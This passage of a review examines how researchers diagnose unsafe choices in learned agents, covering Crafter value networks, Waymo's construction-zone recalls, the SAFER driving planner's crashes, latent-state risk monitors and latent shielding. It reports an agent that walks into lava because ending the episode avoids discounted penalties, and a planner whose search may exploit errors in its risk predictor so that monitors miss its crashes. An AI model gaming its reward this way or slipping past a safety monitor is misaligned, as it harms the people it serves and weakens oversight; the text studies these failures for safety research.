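Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish perceptual failures, in which a linear probe cannot read the answer from the model's states, from cognitive failures, in which the probe can read it but the model still answers wrongly. Perceptual failures call for a better image encoder or sharper images, while cognitive failures call for training that connects what the model encodes with its answers. However, the models only answered questions. A model that gives the wrong word for a pedestrian's direction might still steer correctly if it produced a path instead of text, and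 one that gives the right word might steer incorrectly.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) applied the same idea to a value network. The agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and has no world model. It earns one point the first time it completes each of 22 tasks, and gains or loses 0.1 points whenever its health rises or falls by one unit.

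One of the hardest tasks is to collect a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 moments just before the agent collected its first diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The predicted value was highest when both were present in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% by chance, so it depended on the pickaxe as well as the diamond. In 82.3% of cases, visible water added most to the predicted value when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health.

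The results support the claim that the value network has learned which combinations of things lead to reward. This is weaker than Naderi and colleagues' conclusion that the value network contains an implicit world model, because the network could learn those combinations from past rewards without predicting the next scene. A driving agent's value network could likewise assign a low value to a pedestrian in front of a fast car without predicting where the pedestrian will be a second later.

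The value network did help to explain a fatal habit. In 69% of 10,000 episodes, the agent walked into lava. Lava ends the episode without a penalty, whereas dying slowly from hunger or thirst costs 0.1 points for each unit of health. Late in an episode, the agent has completed most of its tasks and has little reward left to earn. If it loses a unit of health at step D and regains it at a later step U, the two changes are together worth

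−0.1 γᴰ⁻¹ + 0.1 γᵁ⁻¹,

which is always negative, because the discount shrinks the later gain more than the earlier loss. Continuing can then be worth less than zero, the value of ending the episode, as in the case that Martin and colleagues described in theory.

The predicted value was below zero in 72% of the states just before the agent entered the lava. The other 28% need another explanation, such as accidents or errors in the value estimate. In nearly all the states, food, water or energy was almost exhausted, so the agent would soon lose health, which would lower its reward.

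Naderi and colleagues then trained a new agent with a two-point penalty for dying. It stopped walking into lava and more often completed the two hardest tasks, collecting diamonds and eating ripe plants. This is better evidence for the explanation than the value readings alone, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour disappeared.

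## Tracing an unsafe choice to its cause

In June 2026, Waymo recalled the software of 3,871 driverless cars because it could drive them at speed into closed construction zones on freeways. The US road-safety regulator's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (NHTSA, 2026), describes this failure but not its cause. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or done both.

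A car that doesn't recognise the cones needs better perception, while a car that recognises them but crosses the line to avoid something else needs different priorities. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs six times, and Waymo reports that they did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane, and Waymo has not ruled out either cause. Replaying the May drives in simulation without the other hazards could help tell which it was. If a car then stayed out of the closed lane, its priorities were probably wrong, but if it still went in, it probably hadn't recognised the closure.

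Waymo filed the first version of its report on 17 June, before it had described a finished remedy, and the amended version of 2 July keeps the "and/or". The remedy, which all the cars had by 29 June, both improves recognition and changes the priorities, so its results can't show which cause mattered more. The June remedy apparently did not cover every case. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

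The recall reports don't describe how Waymo's software chooses its manoeuvres, but any driving system can overlook a hazard or give it too little priority. If an agent plans with a learned world model, its imagined rollout can also lose a hazard that the latent state contains, or its search can miss a safe plan.

### Telling the four causes apart

In a simulator, a researcher can return to the decision that led to a crash and correct one stage of the decision at a time. If the agent then chooses safely, the corrected stage caused the unsafe choice.

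| Cause | What a researcher would observe | Correction that should make the choice safe |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is missing from the latent state | Probes can't find it, and deleting it from the input barely changes the state | Write the hazard into the latent state |
| The rollout loses the hazard | Probes find it in the present state and in states encoded from the real later frames, but not in the imagined states | Replace the imagined states with the encoded real ones |
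| The hazard gets too little weight | The imagined states contain the collision, but the plan still scores highest | Correct the predicted rewards and risks, or raise the penalty |
| The search misses a safe plan | The model scores a known safe plan above the chosen one | Add the safe plan to the candidates |

If a probe fails to find a hazard in the latent state, that is only weak evidence that the hazard is missing, because a better probe might find it. Deleting the hazard from the input is a stricter test. If the latent state stays the same, no later stage can respond to the hazard.

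To test the rollout, the researcher has to give the world model the actions the car took. SAFER carries out only the first tenth of a second of each plan, so the car may not have followed the rest.

"Too little weight" covers two faults. The small networks that read the imagined states may fail to detect a collision, or they may detect it but the scoring formula gives progress more weight than avoiding the collision. Giving the planner the true rewards and collisions can show which fault is present. If the choice becomes safe, the networks' outputs were wrong, and if it stays unsafe, the formula is at fault.

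Some crashes will need two corrections. A correction must also come early enough, because no plan is safe in the last moments before an impact. Trying full braking and swerving from earlier and earlier moments would show when the agent last had a safe choice.

### One collision, examined four ways

Qu and colleagues ran SAFER's planner, without online adaptation, on the recorded crash described earlier, in which a driver accelerates into a vehicle ahead. At 1.6 seconds before impact, the planner's plan is to brake throughout. This plan scores 48.5, compared with 45.4 for the imitation policy's proposal and 38.2 for the driver's actual actions. So SAFER would have chosen well here, but suppose it had accelerated too.

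A researcher could check whether the latent state represented the vehicle by erasing the vehicle from the bird's-eye image and comparing the latent states with and without it. Qu and colleagues did not do this. The planner's preference for braking suggests that the state contained some information that favored slowing down, though not necessarily information about that vehicle.

For the driver's actual actions, the predicted collision probability starts to rise about 0.8 seconds ahead and reaches 33% just before the impact. The rollout therefore kept some sign of the crash, but 33% is low so close to impact. Feeding the recorded later frames through the encoder would show why. A much higher collision probability from those frames would mean that the rollout had lost part of the hazard, while a probability still near a third would mean that the collision predictor was underestimating a hazard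 that the rollout had kept.

Even this weak prediction was enough to make braking score higher. If the probability rises evenly to 33%, the risk term subtracts between four and five points from the driver's actions. That is less than half of the 10.3-point gap between those actions and the plan, so the predicted return must also have been higher for braking. If accelerating had scored five points more than braking, the risk weight would have had to rise from 50 to a little over 100 to reverse the choice.

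To test the search, the researcher could add Roach's braking from the same moment to the candidate plans. If the model scored it above the accelerating plan, the search had missed a good option. In the actual test, the planner found a braking plan without this addition.

### Predicting other drivers' crashes

Qu and colleagues tested the collision predictor on 450 crashes from SAFER's training data, 150 each with vehicles, pedestrians, and other or unidentified objects. Every tenth of a second, starting three seconds before impact, they gave the world model the recent history and the actions the driver took next, and the predictor estimated the chance of a collision within 1.6 seconds.

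From one second before impact, it gave 95% to 97% of the crashes a probability above 50%. The highest probability it gave in 150 stretches of safe driving was 29%.

The predictor was less accurate about timing. Between 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact, it gave a probability above one half that the crash would happen by the actual time of impact in only 54% to 57% of crashes. In most of the other cases, it predicted that the collision would happen later than it did. Such a delay reduces the planner's risk penalty. For a crash predicted with certainty, the risk term subtracts about 19 points if the predicted impact is after ten steps, but only about 9 if it is after 13.

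These results probably overstate the predictor's accuracy. It had trained on the same collection of crashes, and the safe stretches were not chosen to include near misses. The safe stretches also total only seven and a half minutes of driving. With no false alarms in 150 three-second stretches, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2% of stretches, or one false alarm every two and a half minutes.

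The predictor could also tell crashes from safe driving three seconds before impact, with an AUC of 0.88, even though the collision was still 1.4 seconds beyond its horizon and so the correct probability was zero. It must have been responding partly to things that tend to accompany crashes, such as dense traffic or an erratic driver.

### Why SAFER's own crashes look different

In the 228 test drives of the final system, SAFER had 68 collisions while moving: 47 with vehicles, 20 with pedestrians and one with a fixed object. Qu and colleagues repeated the test on these collisions, using the planner's own plan instead of a recorded driver's actions. The median predicted probability stayed below 2% up to the impact. In the last 1.6 seconds, the predicted probability ever exceeded 50% in only two of the 47 vehicle collisions and one of the 20 pedestrian collisions.

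Much of this drop could come from selection. The planner avoids plans that it predicts will end in a crash, so the crashes that remain are mostly ones it did not predict.

A predictor that catches 95% of bad plans can seem to miss nearly all of them when researchers look only at the planner's remaining crashes. Suppose a planner meets 1,000 situations in which its first plan would cause a crash, and its predictor correctly predicts 95% of those crashes. The planner switches to another plan in 950 cases and crashes in the other 50. Suppose it also meets three situations in which every plan leads to a crash, and the predictor predicts all three. The planner then has 53 crashes, of which the predictor predicted three, or about 6%.

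A much worse predictor would also produce a low share of predicted crashes. If it recognised only half of the bad plans, the planner would have 503 crashes, again with three predicted. That share is below 1%, but the more important difference is that the planner would crash almost ten times as often. Researchers can therefore learn little about the predictor from a low share of predicted crashes unless they also know how many crashes it prevented.

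SAFER's drives contain some evidence that the planner prevents collisions. At 315 moments, the predictor gave the imitation policy's proposal a collision probability above one half. In 98% of these, the planner carried out a plan it predicted to be safe, and 92% passed without a collision in the next three seconds. Nobody ran the rejected proposals in the simulator, so it is unclear how many would have caused a crash.

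The other 8% show that the danger was often real. At SAFER's average speed and collision rate, a collision would occur within three seconds of only about 0.2% of randomly chosen moments. This comparison is rough because many of the 315 moments may belong to the same few encounters. But in some of those encounters, the planner probably rejected one dangerous plan and chose another whose danger it did not predict.

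The two tests differ in more than selection. The final system had been retrained and adapted, it drove on test routes instead of the training routes, and its search may have exploited errors in the risk predictor. Running the final predictor on crashes that DreamerV3 or the imitation policy had on the same test routes would help separate these effects. If it flagged nearly all of them, selection would explain most of the drop, but if it missed most of them, the predictor itself would be unreliable on these routes.

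Replanning could also explain some of the low probabilities. A plan to brake in half a second may be safe if the car follows it, but the planner can postpone the braking again at the next step. Each prediction would then be correct for a plan the car never finished. But replanning can't explain the low probabilities in the last tenth of a second, when the car carries out the action that ends in the crash and the median probability is still below 2%.

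### What the low probabilities say about the cause

Despite the low probabilities, the predictor ranked SAFER's own crashes above safe driving, with an AUC of 0.89 two seconds before impact and 0.95 just before it. None of 300 safe stretches from the same drives reached a probability of 4%, so an alarm set at that level would not have gone off in any of them. At any given moment before impact, though, it would have detected fewer than half of the crashes, because their median probability was below 2%.

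The good ranking suggests that the latent states contain some information about the danger, but it doesn't show that they represent the particular vehicle or pedestrian that SAFER hit. The AUC was at least 0.95 throughout for pedestrian collisions, but the safe stretches may have had fewer pedestrians nearby. Comparing the crashes with near misses at the same distance and speed would be a fairer test.

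A low risk weight is unlikely to be the main cause. A collision probability of 2% throughout the horizon subtracts only one point from a plan's score. Multiplying the weight by ten would raise that to ten points, but it would also increase the effect of every small error in the predictor tenfold. A wider search also seems unlikely to help much. The planner already assigns almost no risk to its chosen plan, so the search would have to find a safer plan that scores even higher.

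Three possible causes remain: the latent state omits the hazard, the rollout loses it, or the predictor fails to recognise it in the imagined states. The predictor's failure probably contributes to the pedestrian collisions, since adapting only the dynamics online did not reduce them. Qu and colleagues did not run the corrections in the table on any of the 68 crashes, so the share of crashes due to each cause is unknown.

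### Warning systems that read latent states

A separate warning system could monitor an agent's latent states and raise an alarm when a collision seems likely. But if the planner already rejects the plans that these states show to be dangerous, the alarm will mostly not go off before the crashes that remain. The system would also have little time to warn of a crash with the driving policies that represented a colliding vehicle clearly only in the last second.

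A warning system can add more if it uses information that the agent does not already use, or if it learned about hazards that the planner's score leaves out. Researchers therefore need to test it on the failures of the agent it will monitor, because a test on other drivers' crashes can make it look far more useful than it is.

In *LSRE*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to detect three situations that are hard to describe in driving rules: an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, a construction zone and a stopped school bus. A large vision-language model labelled one frame in ten as safe or unsafe, and a small classifier learned to reproduce those labels from a world model's latent states. To warn early, the system predicts the next 50 steps, or five seconds, and adds up the classifier's scores, giving later steps less weight.

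Cheng and colleagues tested LSRE on ten-second CARLA clips. It recognised 94% of unsafe frames in familiar kinds of scenes, and 87% in scenes that looked different and had only ten training clips each. It detected 99.8% of the events, with an average warning time of 2.5 seconds. In 30 minutes of routine driving, it wrongly flagged about 1% of frames, or roughly 18 seconds.

Cheng and colleagues measured warning times from the first alarm in a clip, so a false alarm before the event counts as an early warning and can inflate the result. In the familiar emergency-vehicle clips, the published accuracy and recall imply that LSRE flagged about a quarter of the safe frames. Some of these frames probably showed early signs of the event, but others may have been flagged by mistake. No agent acted on the warnings, so the test doesn't show whether they would have prevented anything.

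*RiskWorld* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) assesses the danger of individual objects rather than of the whole scene. It encodes each nearby object's relation to the ego vehicle and predicts how that relation will change over the next three seconds. On RiskBench, a collection of 6,916 CARLA scenarios, it had the best overall F1 score of the systems the team compared, at 63.0.

In collision scenes, however, RiskWorld identified the dangerous object in only 40.4% of the relevant frames. A rule that flags everything within ten metres identified it in 62.4%, but had a false-alarm rate of 15.2% in harmless scenes, compared with 2.1% for RiskWorld. RiskWorld did better close to the event, ranking the dangerous object above all others at the critical frame in 98% of collision scenes.

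The imagined future may not have helped with collisions. When Li and colleagues replaced the step-by-step rollout with a direct prediction of the future, the overall F1 score fell from 63.0 to 60.2, but the score on collision scenes rose from 56.0 to 59.9.

Li and colleagues also gave a separate planner only the objects that RiskWorld had flagged. In scenes with obstacles, the planner's collision rate was 24.2%, compared with 5.3% when it received only the true hazard and zero when it received the whole scene. This tests whether RiskWorld selects the right objects, not whether its warnings improve a planner that already has the whole scene. They describe RiskWorld as a risk monitor, not a closed-loop planner.

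Latent shielding can override the agent's choice of action. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) added a network to a Dreamer agent's world model to predict whether a latent state breaks a safety rule. Before each action, the shield uses the world model to simulate 10 or 20 short futures. If the share that breaks the rule exceeds a threshold, the shield searches for another action with a safe future, and takes a random action if it finds none.

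They tested the shield in closed loop in two very simple environments. In a grid world, the agent had to reach targets without entering red squares. In Cliff Driver, a car had to drive quickly to the edge of a cliff without going over. Its controls sometimes stuck. The table gives the average number of violations per episode. The last column shows the results for a shield that looks ahead with the real simulator instead of a learned model.

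| Environment | No shield | Latent shield | Shield using the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Newly generated grids | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Cliff Driver, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cliff Driver, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The shield may account for only part of the large reduction in the grids. During training, the agent received a penalty whenever the shield intervened, so its policy also learned to avoid the actions that triggered it. Switching the shield off in the final test would show how much of the improvement came from the policy.

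The simulator-based shield had no violations in the grids, so most of the latent shield's remaining violations probably came from errors in its learned model or from sampling only a few futures. In those cases, as with SAFER, the agent's own predictions would have missed the danger.

Overriding an agent's actions can also prevent it from correcting its predictions. An untrained shield may label every state unsafe and stop the agent from gathering the experience that would show otherwise. He et al. therefore left the shield off at the start of training. The agent in the fixed grid still broke the rule about 1,260 times during training, compared with about 2,310 times without a shield, and many of those violations would have been crashes in a real car.
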